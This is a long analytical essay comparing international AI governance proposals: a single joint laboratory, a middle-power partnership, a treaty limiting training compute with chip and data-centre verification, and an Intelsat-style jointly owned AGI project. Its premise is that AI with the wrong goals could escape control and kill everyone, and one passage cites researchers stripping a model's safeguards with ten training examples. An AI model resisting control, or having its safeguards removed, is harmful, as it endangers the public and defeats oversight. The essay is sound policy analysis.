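The usual reason for limiting training runs is that nobody knows how to control an AI system above some level of capability. If that is true, the limit should apply to an international laboratory too. Guards and isolated networks can prevent theft, but they don't give a system the goals its designers intended. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a discussion of a proposed treaty, contrasts nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage, with superintelligence, which could kill its owner along with everyone else if it had the wrong goals. If systems above the limit turn out to be safe, governments will ask why they can't build their own.

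A monopoly would at least mean fewer attempts. If ten companies each trained a system with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one laboratory trained one such system, the chance would be 5%. But the risks may not be independent. If everyone relies on the same method of control and it has an unnoticed flaw, the first attempt is as dangerous as all ten, whoever runs it.

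Defenders of the exclusive design reply that the laboratory would behave differently from the companies. Miotti argues that limiting everyone else's compute would free MAGIC from the race, so it could wait for "compelling affirmative evidence" of safety before building anything more powerful. MAGIC would be exempt from the limit but would still have to show that its work was safe. Wasil thinks the researchers might have 10, 30 or 50 years, depending on technical breakthroughs, relations between the great powers, and how much governments spend on enforcement. Even ten years is far longer than competing companies are likely to allow themselves.

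I think this is a strong argument for ending the race but a weaker one for trusting the laboratory. Miotti concedes that experts do not yet know how to show that an advanced system is safe. MAGIC's own researchers would produce most of the evidence, and the leaders judging it might have promised their voters new medicines and economic growth. No outside group could lawfully repeat the largest experiments to check the results. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of approaches and research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, though more sites would be harder to secure.

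The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, partly avoids the problem. It suggests that low-risk AI might need no international rules and that higher-risk AI would need a licence. Only a joint laboratory could develop very high-risk systems. Nobody, including the laboratory, could develop systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. This seems better than a general exemption, although somebody would have to decide a system's risk category before anyone had built it.

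The case for governments staying out of the race is harder to make once the laboratory has a safe system. The best argument is probably the risk of misuse, since a model that reliably obeys people could still help them make a biological weapon. To reduce that risk, members could keep the weights in one place and give each other supervised access. But the ban would then protect the laboratory's power as well as everyone's safety, and whoever controlled access could threaten to cut a member off.

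### The Oxford blueprint

Some countries already fear being cut off by the United States or China. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that middle powers protect themselves by building frontier models together. They call these countries "bridge powers" because they have substantial AI talent and resources, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo in November 2025. The memo has 29 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

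They argue that such countries would become dependent if they relied on American or Chinese systems, because the supplier could copy their data, raise the price or threaten to cut off the service. But without those systems, their economies and armed forces could fall behind. Downloading free models would not solve the problem for long, because the leading states may stop their companies from releasing models that could be used as weapons.

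The partnership would have a few main sites, and members could contribute money, computing power, data or researchers. It would license its models to members, or perhaps run the models itself and give members access. Abecassis and colleagues take some ideas from CERN, but unlike CERN's founders, they expect their project to strengthen members' armed forces. They also want its managers to decide quickly, without waiting for every government to agree.

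They estimate that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. The first estimate, which excludes staff, multiplies the cost of Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, by 2.4 each year, the average growth from 2016 to 2024. The second multiplies the cost of another xAI project by 1.9 each year. Both are for a single run or cluster, and a leading company may pay for several in a year.

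Abecassis and colleagues warn readers to treat these figures with caution, and other forecasts they cite are much higher. Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, while their own estimate for that year is $1.15 billion. Another forecaster expected clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028, at least ten times their estimate. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, which would pay for roughly one leading cluster in 2028 by their estimate, but only a small part of one by that forecaster's. Abecassis and colleagues don't think the partnership would have to match American spending. They point out that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France built good models for less, though they say those models performed below the frontier.

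The partnership would also start far behind in compute. In October 2025, Epoch AI's database of chip clusters listed the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies combined. These totals are incomplete because the database includes only clusters that Epoch has found. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap considerably if US capacity did not grow. A training run can be split between sites, but Abecassis and colleagues expect that having the chips in one place will remain an advantage.

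Their estimate of talent is the least convincing. They write that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and that a project with good pay and an inspiring purpose could "call home" many of them. The list comes from Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning". The 87 include anyone born outside the two countries, so an Iranian or Russian who has spent decades in California would count, even if their country of birth was unlikely to join. Citations also accumulate over a career, so they may be a poor measure of who can train a frontier model today.

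Abecassis and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for how far free models are behind the frontier. They say more than six months in one place, but elsewhere say that some are only three months behind in certain capabilities. If three months is right, a partnership that ended up four months behind would have spent billions on capabilities its members could have downloaded for free. The partnership might still be worth having as insurance in case developers stopped releasing free models. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a project that never reached the frontier would train researchers, produce useful data and build computing capacity.

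"Sovereignty" has a different meaning in this plan. MAGIC's members would give up the legal right to decide whether to develop frontier AI, while the bridge powers would keep that right and try to gain the practical ability to use it. They would make decisions about the joint models together, so a government might be outvoted on how to license one, but it could still buy from an American company or support its own. They would not have to admit inspectors or ask anyone else to stop developing frontier AI.

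That makes the Oxford plan much easier to join than MAGIC, but it would add another competitor to the race. Abecassis and colleagues hope that the partnership would attract researchers by being responsible, and that this would push other developers to be more careful. They also hope that having their own models would give members more influence over global rules. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, however, an extra team can lead everyone to take more risks. Members would still need American chips, so the United States could hold the project back by refusing to sell them.

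## Treaties to limit AI training and the inspections they need, 2024 to 2026

A treaty could apply a ban to everyone, whereas MAGIC would exempt one laboratory. Probably the most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues published in November 2025 and later revised. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the successor to Shulman's Singularity Institute. They think developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before building it, and they would postpone its creation until somebody has solved that problem.

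Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country. If the United States paused alone, they expect a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their proposed treaty, which has 15 articles, would therefore bind as many states as possible. States would limit the size of training runs and ban research that makes training more efficient, because larger runs and more efficient training can each produce more capable AI.

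### Two governments in charge

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The draft proposed an agency much like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Every member would have one vote in a general conference, and a 15-seat executive council would take most decisions by simple majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the executive council but no veto.

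In the later version, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. They can admit others. The Council appoints a director-general to run a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, check how owners use them and decide which research is too dangerous. In an emergency the director-general can tighten a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Either government can veto the technical body's decisions.

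Scher and colleagues want the Council to reflect the existing distribution of power. The United States and China would delegate some technical work, but neither could be outvoted. Every other member would have to accept decisions on which it had no vote, including amendments to the agreement, which would take effect as soon as the two countries agreed on them. If a French company wanted to train even a medium-sized model, American and Chinese inspectors would have to visit the data centre and both approve the run in writing. Under the earlier draft, the company would have reported the run to an international agency, and 30 days without a reply would normally have counted as approval.

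The revision probably makes the agreement easier for the two leading powers to sign and harder for other countries. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the danger. As a further incentive, members could own large AI clusters and buy AI chips, while non-members normally could not. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but belongs to few international organisations, so it might accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

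### What developers could still train

The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. Developers could make runs between 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10²⁴ FLOP if they first submitted their code, gave officials supervised access to their data and used only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that predate the agreement, so that developers could not simply keep improving them.

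The ban would start at the same level as MAGIC's, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. People could keep using these models, but training a new one of that size would require an exemption, which the technical body might grant for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they expect algorithms to improve.

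To compare a training run with these limits, multiply three numbers:

training compute = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds

An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second during training if it runs at half its maximum speed with low-precision numbers. Suppose a company uses 1,000 of them, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, for five days (432,000 seconds). The run would use 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 432,000, or about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 43 times the Monitored Threshold but less than half the Strict Threshold, so the run would be legal if both inspectors approved it. If it continued, it would become illegal on the twelfth day. If the company were improving an older model instead of training a new one, a lower limit would apply, and the run would reach it after about 28 hours.

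Under the watchdog proposals, a developer could lawfully carry out a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP if its regulator agreed, but that run would be a thousand times over the treaty limit.

Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach each threshold, and suggest when authorities should have registered them:

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
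|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

Under the schedule above, authorities would register clusters of each size, except the very largest, at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. The legal text is probably too strict. It gives states 120 days to find and start monitoring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, while the schedule allows two years for the smallest of them. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The latest version also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, to make it harder to split a large run among many small groups of chips.

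Limits on this scale cannot prevent small but dangerous changes to existing models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20. Scher and colleagues are mainly trying to prevent superintelligence, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

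### Finding the chips

Inspectors would record new AI chips at the factory and track them through sale, transport and installation. This is feasible because few companies are involved, and only two or three make most of the fast memory these chips need. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and account for broken ones until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. To find chips already in use, each government would require owners to report them, then check the reports against sales records and interviews with data centre technicians.

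The resulting register would show how much computing power every company, university and ministry had, and where it was. Rivals who saw it could estimate how large a model each could train. Parts of the system already exist, since manufacturers keep sales records and the United States restricts chip exports, but those records can miss many smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Gomes describes one network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That would buy about 5,000 H100s at 2025 prices, enough to cross the Strict Threshold in under three days. China would have to find and declare its smuggled chips itself, and American officials would have no reliable total to compare with the declaration.

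Gomes argues that restricting AI without offering a supervised alternative leads people to carry on in secret. The agreement offers members an alternative of sorts, because they could keep using their chips in monitored data centres. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

Inspectors would also look for data centres from above. One H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, and the building gives off a lot of heat. Miotti wrote in *Persuasion* in June 2026 that the Federation of American Scientists had used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Somebody could hide a data centre in a factory that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter.

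They think 100,000 chips in one place would be easy to find, and 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The uncertainty about 1,000 chips is a serious weakness, since a hidden cluster of that size could finish a banned training run in 12 days.

Satellites reveal little that rival governments cannot already see, but inspectors inside a building might learn about its security and customers. Military and intelligence agencies have large computers that may have nothing to do with AI, and would not want foreigners near them. The agreement therefore allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. This concession to secrecy is sensible, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of these sites.

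If somebody reported a suspicious building, a member could request a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the Executive Council would first have to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the earlier draft, a majority of the 15 council members could have ordered one.

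### Checking what the chips do

Even a complete register of chips would not show whether owners were obeying the limits on training, because they could lawfully use their chips to run existing models. Unlike uranium, chips carry almost no trace of how they were used, so inspectors would have to watch them in use or find a way to verify the owners' records.

One method is to slow the connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could fit network cables slow enough to make large-scale training impractical but fast enough for the chips to answer users' questions. The inspectors would learn very little about the owner's business, but the method might fail if somebody invented a way to train over slow connections.

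Another method is to have the data centre declare every job. Inspectors would choose some of these jobs, rerun them and check whether the results matched. They could also compare the declarations with the building's power use, heat and network traffic. This gives stronger evidence than cables alone, but anyone rerunning a job needs the same program and data, which may include a company's secret methods or its customers' private information. Inspectors could also miss work on chips the owner never declared.

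In 2025 Scher and colleagues described research on AI verification as being at an early stage. They therefore proposed starting with inspectors stationed permanently at data centres, and requiring owners to switch off any chips the inspectors could not adequately check. Permanent inspection has precedents in other industries, such as nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial plant.

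Better hardware could eventually replace some of these inspectors. A chip might contain a secret key that lets it send a signed message giving its location or the type of work it is doing, without disclosing the work. It might also need renewable permission, perhaps from several governments, to keep running, as Belfield mentions. A company would reveal much less this way than by handing over its records.

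Most of this hardware did not exist in 2025. Some AI chips have secure areas that could support location tracking after a software update, but owners could refuse the update. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) that mechanisms able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. They hoped that once the mechanisms were developed, engineers could fit them to existing chips in another year or two. Until then, self-reporting chips would mainly help against companies and smugglers, because a government could probably defeat the chips' safeguards.

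None of these methods deals well with a model that is already dangerous. If an existing AI can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors must judge what people are using it for, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved greatly since then, so this assumption is probably the most outdated part of the agreement.

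### Asking the people involved

People who know about a secret project may reveal information that cameras cannot capture. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on banned subjects and keep track of their employment. They could also place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations.

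Members would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, offer them and their families asylum, and cancel any contract that stopped people from reporting a violation. These protections go further than those in the nuclear system, which does not explicitly protect informants from government retaliation.

Interviews would intrude considerably on the privacy of companies and researchers. An employee describing a secret project might also reveal lawful trade secrets, and a state would learn which foreign scientists were worth recruiting. The earlier draft included monitoring of researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. The revision drops that and lets a researcher's home government supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Few people are likely to report their government's secret programme while one of its officials is in the room, so anonymous tips would probably matter more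 than interviews.

States have gathered technical information from people before, but nobody has tried to do so across a whole scientific field in peacetime. This approach would work best against a project with many employees. A handful of loyal researchers with ordinary computers could escape notice, especially if they were researching a kind of AI that did not need specialised chips.

### Borrowing from nuclear inspectors

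In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to evaluate states. Krawec considered how complex each would be, whether governments would have to cooperate, who might be willing to adopt it and how soon.

Of the nuclear agency's tools, its database of public information looked easiest to copy. The agency's software searches news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media twice a day, labels each item by country and facility, and passes it to analysts for checking. Independent researchers could build a public version for AI without permission from any government or company. It might reveal a new data centre or a large chip purchase, but would easily miss anything its owner kept secret.

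Krawec rated voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States sometimes tell the nuclear agency about uranium trade that they have no duty to declare, and AI companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks. The companies could add information about computing power, incidents and outside audits. But each company would decide what to reveal, so a lack of reported problems would be weak evidence that there were none.

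Krawec describes three tools in detail and rates an itemised inventory, like the ones nuclear plants must submit, as the least feasible. Data centres could confidentially list their chips, memory and networking equipment, but someone would need the power to compel them. Scher and colleagues ask for such a list within the agreement's first four months. Krawec was judging what people could do soon under existing institutions, so an inventory might still work under a treaty. The low rating does show that a treaty would need substantial political authority before its inspectors could begin even basic accounting.

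Chips should be easier to count than plutonium dissolved in a tank, because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. Krawec draws a more useful lesson from the nuclear agency's practice of comparing states' reports with its inspectors' findings and information from other sources. A state hiding a data centre would have to falsify its register, conceal the purchases, disguise the power supply and keep the staff quiet. It might manage any one of these, but doing them all for years would be much harder.

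### Control over research and publication

The limits on research would be more intrusive than chip inspections. States would have to restrict research that could significantly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it. They would also have to restrict work on better AI chips and on methods of training across scattered computers, which could defeat inspections. The technical body would classify each subject as prohibited or controlled, and researchers could continue work on controlled subjects under monitoring.

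Member countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Each would set up an agency to explain the rules and punish people who broke them. A professor who found a much cheaper way to train a language model would have to report it through a secure channel instead of publishing it. Police and courts in the professor's country would enforce the rule, but an international body would decide where it applied, subject to American and Chinese vetoes.

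The revision narrows the earlier draft's restrictions. That draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed restricting any improvement in the methods used to create frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The revision restricts research into other kinds of AI only if it would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It also protects research on particular uses, such as drug discovery and climate modelling. The boundary would still be hard to draw, because a technique invented to find new drugs might also produce a better general-purpose model.

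Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the training limits last. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovers it. American courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

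Governments have less control over AI knowledge than they had over nuclear secrets in 1946. Wartime projects had employed most of the experts on atomic bombs, while modern AI has grown largely through open publication. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. American controls on cryptography are a closer comparison because they also covered mathematics with peaceful uses. The government relaxed those controls in 1996.

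A ban would probably still slow research considerably, because most scientists want to keep their jobs and obey the law, and large projects need money and staff. Researchers have also accepted limits voluntarily, as biologists did in 1975 when they agreed not to carry out certain genetic experiments. But that limit came from colleagues who had decided the experiments were too dangerous, whereas many AI researchers would see this ban as a foreign government telling them what they may think about.

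Scher and colleagues admit that governments could use the monitoring of chips and researchers for repression. They reply that superintelligence would be worse, because as few as one to ten people might control it. This reply is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. Someone who doubts that would see the treaty as a real loss of freedom to prevent a danger that might never come.

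### Punishing violations and leaving

A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. But because the Council acts by consensus, it could not find against the United States or China without the accused government's consent. Baruch insisted in 1946 that violators must not have such a veto.

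Scher and colleagues avoid the veto by allowing members to act alone. A member with credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotaging computers to bombing data centres. Force must be a last resort, proportionate and aimed only at stopping the project. The attacker must publicly explain what would lead it to end the attack, and may not permanently occupy territory. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any criticism of itself.

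The same rule covers countries that never joined, so a state could be attacked for AI work that was legal under its own law and that it had never promised to stop. The agreement relies on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how far that right permits force before an attack happens, and training an AI model is very different from a conventional attack.

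Scher and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a government that feared extinction would act whatever the treaty said, and that clear conditions make both cheating and unjustified attacks less likely. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. But inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after those strikes, and model weights would be much easier to hide. The threat would also be less credible between the United States and China than against a weak country, because both have nuclear weapons.

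A member can leave with 12 months' notice. During that year it must destroy its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or move them out of the country under the Council's control. For South Korea, this would mean giving up much of an industry that also supplies phones and ordinary computers. A former member would remain subject to Protective Actions, so leaving would not restore its right to develop advanced AI.

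Scher and colleagues want to avoid another exit like North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also mention stronger measures, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. The switches would make a sudden race harder, but either country could also use them as a weapon in an unrelated dispute.

### Falling compute needs and missing political will

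Even if everyone obeyed a treaty, it would weaken if better algorithms kept reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls about threefold a year. A single invention can reduce it by more, as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, did when it cut the requirement about sevenfold.

Sixteen unmonitored H100 chips would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold today. If algorithms improved threefold a year, then in a little over four years the same chips could train an equally capable model in a week. If the research ban slowed improvement to 1.5-fold a year, reaching that point would take about eleven years. The technical body could lower the thresholds in response, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable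 and perhaps impossible. A halt lasting decades therefore depends mostly on the research ban, which is the part inspectors would find hardest to check.

Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but they said that states were not ready to do so. They say the same about states' readiness in the version published in July 2026. Miotti, who supports a ban, also admits that there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation".

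They outline a gradual route to build support. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Later they would exchange confidential information about their most important systems, warn each other before large training runs and test ways of checking chips. The two countries would negotiate binding limits only after these steps. Arms control has often developed this way. But while the governments built trust, developers could keep training larger models and building more data centres, which would make the treaty harder to verify.

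## A jointly owned AGI company on the Intelsat model, 2025 to 2026

Governments that will not agree to stop building advanced AI might still agree to own it together. In January 2026, Forethought published a note by the philosopher William MacAskill proposing such a plan. The United States and eight allies would develop AGI through an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat's members paid for the network, voted in proportion to their stakes and earned a return on their money. MacAskill prefers this model to CERN's because he expects people to use AGI mainly for commerce, whereas CERN does pure science.

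### How Intelsat began

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, explains why the United States didn't build a satellite network alone, although it could have. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it planned its own global system. Its satellites would have needed expensive ground stations, and most telephone traffic ran between America and Europe, so AT&T had little reason to serve poor countries. The US government wanted those countries connected because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence there. It also wanted a quick victory in space. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. The following month he announced plans for a global satellite network in the speech that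 set the goal of a Moon landing.

In 1962 Congress set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build the satellite network with other countries. American officials kept the UN out of the negotiations because they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote per country. West European governments considered a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964.

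The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the full terms. The members expected the network to cost $200 million. Each paid a fixed percentage, called its quota, and received the same percentage of the ownership and votes. The United States had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. MacAskill and Hadshar put the American quota at 60.1%, but the quotas in the treaty add up to 100% only if it is 61.0%. COMSAT managed the network, cast the American votes and bought the satellites from other companies. Members could use inventions from this work without paying royalties.

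Ordinary questions needed only a simple majority, so the American votes were enough. On 14 subjects, including budgets and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5% of the votes, so the United States also needed some European support. If members had not agreed on some of these subjects after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points, and the United States needed only those three allies. Quotas shrank as new members joined, but newcomers together could take no more than 17%. The American share therefore could not fall below 61.0% × 0.83, or about 50.6%. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

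### What replaced the interim terms

The allies accepted American control partly because it was temporary. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would get a better deal later, and the Americans tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Under the 1964 agreement, members aimed to have final terms in force by January 1970, but the terms did not take effect until February 1973. The interim terms continued until then, which favoured the United States.

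The final terms reduced American power. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) capped each member at 40% of the votes on the board. A substantive decision normally needed the support of at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could still block most proposals alone. But a proposal also passed if all but three of the governors supported it, however few votes they held, so the United States could no longer block a proposal that nearly all the other governors supported. COMSAT stopped managing the system in 1979.

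Intelsat did what its founders wanted. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, stayed small. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, although its treaty did little to protect that position. Under the 1971 terms, a member that wanted its own international satellites had to consult the others, but they could only make recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt. American control of rockets probably mattered more. A 1965 presidential order stopped rival communications satellites from launching in the United States, and until 1979 Western Europe had no rocket that could put one into the high orbit Intelsat used. Regional satellite networks and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's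 business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### Where satellites and AGI differ

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat proves several countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. They also note that the AI market is already worth more than $600 billion, compared with about $23 billion for satellite communications. They think larger gains could make agreement easier, because even a small share would be valuable. However, AGI would also be much more useful in war. Armed forces built their own satellites for secret communications and left Intelsat to civilians, but a single AGI system could both run a business and plan a cyberattack.

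The United States also depends on its allies more than it did in 1964. Back then, it needed other countries mainly for ground stations and agreement on radio frequencies. Today it cannot make the best AI chips without TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. This gives other countries more bargaining power, although MacAskill and Hadshar point out that negotiations between more equal partners may take longer. The US government also developed much of the early satellite technology and owned all the American rockets, whereas private companies own nearly all AI chips.

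In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader objected that a project with many member countries could hardly stop the technology from spreading. The reply was that Intelsat shared all its technical information but an AGI project could share less. In fact, the 1964 Intelsat agreement already excluded rocket inventions from the information members shared, and the same rockets could carry nuclear warheads. This is a useful precedent for sharing a technology's profits while protecting its most dangerous part.

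The promise to renegotiate is the hardest part of the Intelsat model to apply to AGI. The allies valued that promise in 1964 because they expected to be stronger by the time talks began. If AGI enlarges the American lead, they will be weaker. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States may then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for control at the start. A country with AGI might also need its partners' scientists and factories much less, whereas Intelsat always needed ground stations abroad.

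### MacAskill's design

The main idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that the United States would run the project from day to day, while other countries would have real influence over a few decisions. MacAskill supplies the details and a draft treaty, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries could join later by buying shares.

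Under the draft treaty, members would need the organisation's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit proposed for MAGIC. They would also accept checks that the model was not gaining the ability to do a meaningful part of AI research by itself. The treaty text is closer to a licensing system, in which the project would license its own potential competitors, than to the ban on all frontier training outside the project that MacAskill's summary describes.

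The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants the project to be far enough ahead that it can slow down, or pause for a few months at a time, once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, whereas Abecassis and colleagues projected $6.6 billion for 2028, so governments would be committing to a very uncertain cost.

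Several parts of the design are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. Only half of the computing power would be on American soil, with the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill does not say how many of them would have to agree to use one. New Zealand could halt the whole project if one country could act alone, but the switches would be useless against the United States if all nine had to agree. He suspects that the United States would reject the switches anyway. As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

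The founders would also divide control of the encrypted model weights, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of six of the nine. They could do this with a standard method called secret sharing. The key is a point on a curve whose equation has six unknown numbers, and each founder receives a different point on it. Any six founders can combine their points to work out the equation and find the key, but five points reveal nothing about it. This protects the weights better in storage than in use, because a computer has to unlock them to run the model, and whoever controls the computer, probably an American company, might copy them then.

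Countries that stayed out would receive part of the profits, access to some of the project's models and the right to trade in AI products, as long as they remained "in good standing". To keep that status, they could not attack members, including by cyberattack, or train models above the limit without permission. Any country that lost its good standing would be shut out of all AI-related trade. Members would promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty.

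Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on final terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, and an expert committee could decide when AGI had been developed. The draft has no provision for a missed deadline or for members leaving, whereas Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice. Five years may be far too long if AI advances as quickly after AGI as MacAskill thinks it might, because the project could make most of the important decisions before members negotiate the final terms.

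### Who could outvote whom

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half according to population. Countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies and individuals would have no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and the other members could never outvote it.

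A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes. The treaty's list of major decisions includes which company to hire, what values and limits to build into the AI, when to release a model, whether a country is in good standing, how to enforce the rules, and any change to the treaty. Members would also need a two-thirds majority to adopt a safety policy for developing AI.

The treaty does not specify whether this means two-thirds of all shares or only of those that can vote. It is also unclear whether countries could vote with the reserved 10%. The answers determine how much the other founders' votes are worth:

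| Shares that count | Total | US share of votes | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the reserved 10% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | none |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | none |

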